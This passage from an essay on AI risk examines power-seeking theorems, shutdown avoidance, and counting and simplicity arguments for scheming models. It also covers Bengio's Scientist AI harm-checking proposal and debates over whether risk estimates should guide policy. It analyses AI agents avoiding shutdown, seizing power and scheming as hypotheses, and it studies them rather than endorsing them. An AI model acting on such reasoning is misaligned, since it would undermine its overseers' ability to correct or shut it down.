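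Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when a ghost will kill the player if they go left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible outcomes open. With 1,000 such outcomes, staying alive would be best for 99.9% of the reorderings. However, most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's actual score, so we can learn little from this figure about an agent trained to score points.

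They define the power of a state *s* as roughly the average, over reward functions *R*, of how well the agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

*V*\* is the most reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change its current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either A or B has a power of 2/3.

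The average in this definition already requires a distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its weight on a function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the greatest possible power. They also show that an optimal agent need not seek power. In one of their environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

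The main theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't require a distribution over the numbers themselves, since it holds for the orbit of each reward function separately. But they count each member of an orbit equally, which amounts to applying the principle of indifference to the reorderings. They acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that some members may be more likely in practice, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A developer who is 90% sure of having trained an AI to value shutdown most would put 90% probability on the first two rows of the table, and the theorem is no reason to change that.

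### Gallow's random desires

Gallow puts a probability distribution over desires directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible world, meaning a complete way that things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies her. His distribution meets three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it.
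- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes others.

For some results he also assumes that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. He thinks anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should want a distribution like this, because it doesn't favor any particular desires.

In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, she can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds that she is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Her expected utility for an option is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single numbers. Suppose one option leads to a single world for certain, and two others each lead to one of four equally likely worlds, with no worlds shared between options. With normally distributed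 desires, Sia chooses the certain option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

This bias doesn't clearly support anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests it may even count against cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't be sure what she would choose with an improved mind.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she likes more, while changing them leads to a third. If the values she assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example.

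The last bias he identifies is towards actions that leave more choices open. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a 1/5 probability of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. The result holds whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or decides day by day.

Gallow should therefore agree that an agent with random desires will probably stay on when shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two. He doubts that this amounts to a drive for survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. She therefore has six possible plans, and only one avoids the gun. If she were equally likely to choose each plan, she would very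 probably play. She is biased towards actions that might lead to more choices, and some of those actions are dangerous.

He also doesn't think the biases clearly favour getting rid of people. A future without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. A future without humans might also contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. And a choice that the biases favour can still be unlikely. If you ask someone to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

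Gallow also distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it.

### Two objections to Gallow

One critic objected that Gallow's decision problems leave out the actions in dispute, such as improving technology or gathering resources, which an agent does early on so that it can achieve more later. The critic also thought that when the options are complete plans, the 50–50 result does not establish how likely such actions are. Suppose Sia has 100 plans, of which 90 begin with gathering resources, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. She is as likely to prefer any one plan to another as the reverse, yet there is a 90% chance that she will begin by gathering resources.

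Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove results about every decision instead of modelling a particular one. He accepted that more plans might begin with gathering resources, but thought those plans might also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be larger.

The objection shows that the 50–50 result is not evidence against convergence. Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false" because, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely to pursue the item than not. But Bostrom claimed only that the items are useful in a wide range of situations, and a few exceptions don't refute that. To say how common the exceptions are, we would need a measure over decisions as well as over desires, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to construct one.

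Other critics reject Gallow's assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are independent. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will like a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Gallow challenged his critics to say which distribution they would use instead. This is fair, because anyone who thinks that random desires probably lead to power-seeking also needs a distribution.

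The choice can make a large difference. In the shutdown example, suppose A and B are alike, so that Sia's attitudes to them have a correlation of 0.9, while her attitude to shutdown is independent of both. With normally distributed desires, the probability that she prefers to stay on falls from 67% to 55%. If she always valued A and B equally, it would be 50%, because staying on would in effect offer her a single outcome. One critic answers the challenge by arguing that the only non-arbitrary measure is the one that actual training produces, which nobody can yet write down.

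### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the distribution than Gallow does. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. The utilities needn't be independent of one another. He then asks whether such an agent will choose the more powerful of two positions.

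A position here means a point in a decision tree, together with all the choices and chance events that could follow. It gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and it gives more power if that set is larger. Tarsney considers four ways to make "larger" precise:

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
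| Every lottery that the other offers, and some others | With a probability above 50% |
| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A larger set, once we swap some of the outcomes | With a probability of at least 50% |
| A set that extends in every direction, once we swap some of the outcomes | With a probability above 50% |

The agent is not certain to choose the more powerful position in the first case, because it may not prefer any of the extra lotteries. In the third case, the extra options may make no difference. Suppose the first position gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the second offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The agent will pick the second position only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and the probability that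 it does is 50%.

These results give some support to Bostrom's list. If a surviving agent can always do nothing, and so get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, survival never reduces its options. Free information doesn't reduce them either, since the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power may extend its options in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this is a considerable idealisation. An agent may also run some risk to reach a more powerful position, so the results concern what it will pursue as well as what would be useful to have.

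Gallow remarked that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, since gaining an ability without giving anything up can't do any harm. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. But he concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so the two stricter definitions, which don't allow for swapping outcomes, will rarely apply.

He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, prefers the first position because its expected utility there is 1, compared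 with 0.92 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, prefers the second position because its expected utility there is 0.25, compared with 0.11 in the first.

Both kinds of agent are possible under a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we have to know which kind is more common. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence may help little in predicting what agents will do when we know nothing about their goals.

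### Pursuing power to a catastrophic degree

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that writers often move between three claims. *Goal realisation* is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

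Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI that found power useful might also have other aims that limited what it would do to get it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last of the three claims, and Thorstad denies that the leading arguments establish it.

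He is right about the theorem of Turner and colleagues. It shows that optimal agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. An agent might avoid shutdown by hiding or by being too useful to turn off. The argument would work if taking control of humanity were the only way to avoid shutdown, but the theorem doesn't show that.

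Thorstad also asks what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep, which an agent could move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the earlier example, if ten states replaced S, staying on would be best in only 2/12 of the reorderings, down from 2/3. If this works, shutdown avoidance has an easy solution. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would treat all the harmless states as much the same, then we shouldn't have counted states to begin with.

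Dreamland would not solve much if an AI wanted something outside it. The example is a stronger objection to using the count as a prior. It is another case of partition dependence, since the probability of avoiding shutdown changes when we divide the harmless outcomes more finely.

Thorstad's last objection is that the number of bad reorderings doesn't show how likely they are. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping his values for the two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to avoid becoming one, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made the swapped values very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes would greatly increase the number of bad reorderings without making him more dangerous. He thinks a superintelligent AI with imperfect but reasonable training could likewise be very unlikely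 to have the reordered values.

This is a good reason not to treat the reorderings as equally probable, and Turner and colleagues had already allowed for unequal probabilities. But Thorstad's view that a capable AI would probably learn acceptable values is also a claim about which goals are probable, so it too needs evidence. He reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A scheming AI would have given the same answer, so the refusal hardly changes the odds of scheming.

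### The case for convergence at high stakes

Defenders of convergence can reply that they don't need a complete ranking of positions by power. Tarsney points out that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as good. So if an AI has a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, it matters much less that some positions can't be ranked.

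We can roughly model this by scaling the agent's utilities from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Successfully gaining power would be worth about 1. If failure is worth 0, the agent should try whenever its chance of success exceeds the utility it expects from not trying. An agent that expects 0.3 should try if its chance is above 30%, while one that expects 0.95 should hold back unless success is almost certain. The agent's preferences among outcomes affect this threshold only through how satisfied it expects to be without power.

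The argument would establish catastrophic goal pursuit if the agent could get this much power only by taking it from people. That assumption doesn't hold for power in general. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group ordering pizza has absolute power over the toppings, because the others would go along with any suggestion. But people would not defer to an AI in this way about the future of the world, so the assumption is reasonable for AI systems whose aims conflict with ours.

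The reply has other conditions that are harder to meet. The AI must have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which Tarsney thinks it might not have in a world with many competing powers. It must also lack a strong aversion to seizing power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But developers can train a model to avoid seizing power, so we do know something about the preferences it is likely to have, even if we aren't sure the training will work.

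### How much weight to give random goals

The probability that an AI seeks power depends on which goals it might have, how likely each one is, and how likely it is to seek power if it has that goal:

$$P(\text{seeks power})=\sum_g P(\text{seeks power}\mid g)\,P(g)$$

The theorems concern the first factor, the probability of seeking power given a goal *g*, and assume the second, the measure over goals. Given that measure and a particular decision, we can work out the total, which was two thirds in the shutdown example. The results that sceptics cite also assume a measure. Gallow proves, for example, that in a one-off decision between three options, a random Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one, including shutdown. Both figures depend on the assumption that the AI's goals are random, and without it neither is a reason for reassurance or alarm about a real AI.

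Suppose that, with probability *w*, training fails and leaves an AI with effectively random goals, and that otherwise the AI accepts shutdown. If there is one possible outcome after shutdown and two after staying on, the probability that it avoids shutdown is two thirds of *w*. That is about 0.7% if *w* is 1%, 7% if *w* is 10%, and 33% if *w* is 50%. With 1,000 possible outcomes after staying on, the figures rise to almost exactly 1%, 10% and 50%. So once an AI has many options, nearly all the disagreement is about *w*. These are probabilities of avoiding shutdown, and several of Carlsmith's six claims would still have to be true for a catastrophe to follow.

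Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about, and the same could be said of a 7% chance. But neither figure follows from a theorem about random goals, because *w* depends on how often training fails and what goals the AI ends up with when it does.

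## Simplicity priors and the biases of training

A prior on an AI's goals can favor some goals over others. Many arguments about scheming give simpler goals more weight, and computer science has an exact measure of simplicity that could turn this preference into a prior. The same measure is the basis of an ambitious objective prior that covers every hypothesis a computer could represent.

### The universal prior

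In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting hypotheses by the length of the programs that compute them. We first choose a programming language *U* in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The complexity of a hypothesis *h* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that generates its predictions, and the universal prior gives *h* a weight that halves with every extra bit:

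$$K_U(h)=\min\{\ell(p):U(p)=h\},\qquad P_U(h)\propto 2^{-K_U(h)}$$

A hypothesis that needs 100 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110. The weights are powers of two because the prior treats a program as if each bit were chosen by tossing a fair coin, which gives any particular 100-bit program a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. So the universal prior also relies on indifference, but over bits of code instead of hypotheses.

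Unlike Huemer's sceptic, someone with this prior can learn from experience. After 98 passes, "the model always passes" and "the model passes 98 times and then fails" both fit the data. The second gets less weight because it is a longer program, with extra bits to state when the change comes.

Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest one for a hypothesis, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some programs never finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A shorter program that has run for a year might be about to produce the right answer, or it might run forever. Any program we find sets an upper limit on the hypothesis's complexity, but we may never learn how far below that limit the true value lies.

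### What the choice of language can change

The universal prior also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two suitable languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every hypothesis,

$$|K_U(h)-K_V(h)|\le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for *V* written in *U*. Putting it in front of any *V* program gives a *U* program that does the same thing. The added length is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

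The choice of language can matter a great deal, though people often treat it as unimportant because it only adds a constant. Carlsmith finds it unclear when such constants matter. If the constant *c* is 20 bits, changing the language can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Twenty bits is only two and a half characters of ordinary text, and a practical interpreter is far longer. Suppose an engineer's odds of scheming are 1 to 99. If a new language makes the scheming hypothesis 20 bits shorter and leaves its rival's length unchanged, the engineer's credence in scheming rises from 1% to 99.99% without any new evidence. If the new language also made the rival 20 bits longer, the odds would change by a factor of about a trillion.

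One reply is that most of these languages are irrelevant. An online commenter, dxu, argues that no physical system could implement some of them, and that the same goals would count as "natural" or "unnatural" in virtually all the others. This is plausible for extreme cases, since "make paperclips" should take less code than "make paperclips until a Tuesday in 2031, then make staples" in any sensible language.

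But the goals in dispute, such as following instructions or gathering resources, are all fairly natural. Two languages can also agree on which goal is simpler but disagree about how much simpler. A gap of 5 bits gives odds of 32 to 1, while a gap of 25 bits gives about 34 million to 1. The reply seems to depend on what Carlsmith calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that the various measures capture imperfectly. He thinks the view may have merit, since different measures often give similar results, but he doesn't want to assume it.

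### Two questions about simplicity

The universal prior is a rule for weighing hypotheses that favors simpler ones. Whether training tends to produce simple models is a separate question about a physical process, and answering it takes experiments. For example, "gradient descent produces enormous lookup tables" is a simple hypothesis about complicated models, and someone who always prefers simple hypotheses might have good reason to believe it.

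Simplicity arguments for expecting scheming must be about the simplicity of the algorithm inside a trained model, not of the hypothesis that training produces a schemer. Carlsmith therefore asks how simple that algorithm is.

The usual explanation of why simplicity helps a network doesn't carry over easily to its goals. If patterns in the world are mostly simple, a network biased towards simple functions will predict new data well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this explanation assumes simpler models really are better. Carlsmith observes that while a simple theory can be more likely to match the facts, on most views there are no true goals for a simple goal to match.

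### A schemer's shorter goal

Like the counting argument, the simplicity argument for scheming starts from the premise that many different goals could motivate a schemer. Training can therefore select a very simple one, whereas the particular goal an honest model needs may be complicated. In a toy analysis from 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger assumed that the different classes of model have the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, so they differ only in the length of their goals.

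Simplicity could affect training in two ways. A simpler goal might take up fewer parameters, leaving more for tasks that earn reward. Alternatively, gradient descent might favour simple solutions even when they earn no extra reward, which would make simplicity what Carlsmith calls an extra criterion. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling.

He estimates the size of the advantage for a model with a trillion parameters. If the model uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters on average. A schemer that didn't need the concept of honesty would therefore save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

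Even this is probably too generous, because a schemer also has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to share their goal. The comparison should therefore count only the parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, any of which could serve as a goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest schemer's goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

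The schemer's advantage is probably negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees up parameters. But if the probability of training producing a model halved with every extra bit, as in the universal prior, a 50-bit difference would favour the schemer's goal by 2⁵⁰ to 1. So we can infer little about the probability of scheming from Carlsmith's estimate until we know how strongly training favours simplicity.

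If training favoured simplicity very strongly, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen, which had nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that training makes the concepts it uses simpler to pursue, but those concepts include the developers' intended goal and the reward itself. Strong selection for simplicity might also keep changing a schemer's goal after it began to scheme, which would remove its reason for scheming. A schemer also has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, which might take parameters that an honest model doesn't need. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but the differences may be quite small.

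Belrose and Pope have a more basic objection. In an efficient language, likely hypotheses have short descriptions, so calling scheming "simple" in that sense just means that it is likely and can't also be a reason to think so. Carlsmith similarly calls this sense "trivial simplicity" and distinguishes it from Occam's razor, the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are more likely to be true.

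*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several notions of simplicity that aren't equivalent, such as how slowly a network's output varies with its input and how many linear pieces it consists of. Some apparent simplicity reflects only how a network stores its function. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change what the network computes. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "false simplicity" for properties, such as having small weights, that can change in this way while the function stays the same.

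### What random networks compute

Researchers can avoid defining simplicity as likelihood by choosing a measure of simplicity first and then checking how often networks produce functions that score as simple. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using small networks that take seven binary inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

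The probability that a random network computed a particular function fell roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rose. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in the ordinary networks these two effects nearly cancelled, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. By contrast, a function drawn uniformly from all the possible functions would almost always have close to the maximum complexity.

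They also weakened this bias in some networks by starting them with much more widely spread weights. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias, which chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data, did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the bias towards simplicity helps networks generalise, at least for functions this small.

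This bias resembles the universal prior, since in both cases the probability falls exponentially with complexity, but the two may not be the same. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, disproportionately large regions of parameter space correspond to functions that much narrower networks could also compute. The paper leaves open whether networks favour every kind of short program, and what this would mean for the methods people use to train them.

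### Does gradient descent follow the same odds?

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by setting weights at random until a network happens to work. They usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small sample of the data. The distribution over random networks would still be a good guide if SGD found functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling.

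Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea. They treated the distribution over functions in random networks as a prior *P*(*f*). A function that fits the training data *S* perfectly then has a posterior probability of

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is the probability of getting *f* by drawing random networks and keeping only those with no training errors. For each experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared, identifying a function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples. They estimated the posterior separately, with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

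The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated for several kinds of network, on tasks that included classifying images and film reviews. The functions' posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few with high probabilities. The smaller differences that remained depended on choices such as the training algorithm and the number of examples in each step.

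A prior of this kind is a physical chance rather than an opinion, and researchers can estimate it by sampling. By the Principal Principle, someone who knew a training process's chance of producing a schemer should normally adopt it as their credence. If gradient descent always behaved like random sampling, part of the dispute about priors would become a measurement problem.

Later experiments show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't always behave that way. Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compared SGD with "Guess and Check", which draws random networks and keeps those with no training errors. With at most 32 training examples, SGD generalised better. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and found that typical networks with low training error often generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, or better.

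Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Guess and Check would have taken far too long with hundreds of examples. Instead, they used a random walk through the possible weights, designed to steer away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. This let them estimate how many networks had each combination. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights, on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The random column shows the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

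| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

In most cases the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling shrank as the data grew. A deeper network on MNIST was an exception: its gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The trend might continue until the two methods perform alike, but 600 images is too few to show this, and Pakman and colleagues say they aren't trying to model large-scale training.

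### Measuring the volume of a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can estimate how much of the parameter space around the trained weights produces nearly the same behavior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call this the network's local volume in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They move from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original's by more than a fixed amount, then repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume. They favor directions where the weights can move a long way with little effect, because the estimates would otherwise be far too small.

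For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights would land in this region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Training is far more likely than random guessing to produce such a model, so the estimate is useful mainly for comparing networks. When they "poisoned" an image classifier so that it generalised badly, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done, it ended up with a smaller volume than a normal classifier. This fits the idea that networks which generalise well take up more of the parameter space. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the training, and fell below the normal one only after about 30,000 steps.

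They think training probably doesn't sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior, but they endorse weaker versions of the idea. They also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. An error of 0.001% in the exponent for Pythia would change the probability by 3,600 orders of magnitude. Researchers could compare the volumes of honest and scheming networks only if the errors in their estimates almost entirely cancelled out.

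### From functions to goals

Suppose nonetheless that gradient descent did sample networks in proportion to their volume. The odds of scheming after training would then be

$$\frac{\text{total volume of schemers that fit the training data}}{\text{total volume of non-schemers that fit the training data}}$$

Nobody knows either number. To estimate them, researchers would need a way to tell from a network's weights or behaviour whether it was a schemer, and would then have to add up the volumes of all the networks in each class. Measuring one honest network and one schemer wouldn't be enough, because one network's volume is a poor guide to the total volume of its class.

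The experiments also define functions too narrowly to distinguish between models with different goals. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to a particular set of test examples. An honest model and a schemer that gave the same answers on every test would therefore count as one function, and we could not infer from its probability how likely each model was.

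Much simpler networks can differ in ways that a test misses. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that learned a kind of arithmetic and were then made to memorise some incorrect data. Networks sampled from large regions of the parameter space still got about 95% on the original test, while conventionally trained ones fell to about 75%, even though both had generalised well beforehand. Two networks can therefore do equally well on a test and respond very differently to later training, although this result has nothing to do with scheming.

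The experiments also start from random weights, whereas a chatbot has already learned from human writing when its developer begins training it to be helpful. The relevant prior for the chatbot is the distribution of goals that this earlier training makes easy to reach, which we can't get by measuring volumes around random weights. These results, like the parody about overfitting, refute the assumption that training picks uniformly among functions, but they are compatible with either a high or a low probability of scheming.

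### A prior written into an AI

Most people who estimate AI risk can leave their prior vague, but anyone who builds an AI that reasons explicitly by Bayes' rule has to choose one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it. Scientist AI would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. People could use it to check another AI's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

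The prior over theories would favour short descriptions, as the universal prior does. For the safety check to work, the true theory, or one that makes much the same predictions about harm, must start with enough weight. If its prior is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. If the prior is positive, a standard result in probability gives some protection. Suppose the true theory has prior π and the system updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δπ. The system's average estimate of harm must therefore be at least δπ times the true probability of harm, which gives

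$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm})\le \frac{P_{\text{average}}(\text{harm})}{\delta\pi}$$

If π is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, the system can guarantee a true risk below 1% only by blocking every action with an average estimate above 1 in 10 million. If the system used a language in which the true theory was 20 bits longer, that limit would fall to about 1 in 10 trillion, and the system might have to block almost everything. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, derives less crude limits by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic, but those limits also depend on the true theory having enough weight.

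Some writers argue that a prior based only on program length could also lead to deceptive predictions, because the shortest program for a set of observations might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent agents evolve. These agents might make accurate predictions until a false one served their purposes. Carlsmith doubts that such arguments deserve much weight, partly because they assume an unlimited search through all possible programs. A designer could also assign a lower prior probability to programs that take a long time to run, but would then have to decide how much lower.

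No real system could consider every theory, so Scientist AI would use a neural network trained to approximate the posterior. With unlimited training, the network should converge on the answers that the chosen prior implies. With limited training, the inductive biases of gradient descent would also influence which theories it found and how much weight it gave them. Its designers would have to show that those biases didn't make the network overlook or underweight theories that predict harm.

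## The case that no estimate is good enough for policy

A government that acts on a poor prior can seriously harm other people, whereas a forecaster who starts from the same prior risks little more than a reputation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, therefore argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any existing estimate of existential risk from AI. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials want to restrict the open release of AI models, for example, they owe an explanation to the people who would lose by it. Citing a forecaster's 10% estimate of the risk doesn't explain much unless the forecaster can say where the 10% came from.

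The dilemma about priors began with the premise that an estimate can guide decisions only if its author can justify the prior. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar premise for governments, but not for companies or researchers, and Narayanan advises a large panel of AI forecasters. In 2026 they reissued their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they thought the estimates had gained influence since 2024 without becoming more rigorous.

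### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or appeal to personal judgement.

Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk of an accident. They look at past accidents among a reference class of similar drivers. A different class might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could also class the event with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference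 classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps answer the main open questions, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

We can deduce a probability without past cases if we have a reliable model. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. Researchers can also use models to estimate the risk from asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. We have no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier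 than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't help estimate whether people will keep control.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Carlsmith's six claims make his reasoning easier to follow, but he still assigns a credence to each one by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who appeal to judgement are still using induction and deduction, without having to explain how. Careful forecasters also allow for the possibility that their whole model is wrong, but they can't get that probability from a model.

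### The Popperian objection

Some critics regard a probability of AI catastrophe as meaningless. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument from the 1950s that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that if we could predict next century's discoveries, we would already have made them. The physicist David Deutsch developed this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), using the word "prophecy" for attempts to foresee things that depend on future knowledge. The outcome of advanced AI depends on discoveries about how to build and control it, so on this view an estimate of 10% is also prophecy. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast influenced by Popper, object especially to calculations that treat such estimates as if they were frequencies measured from data.

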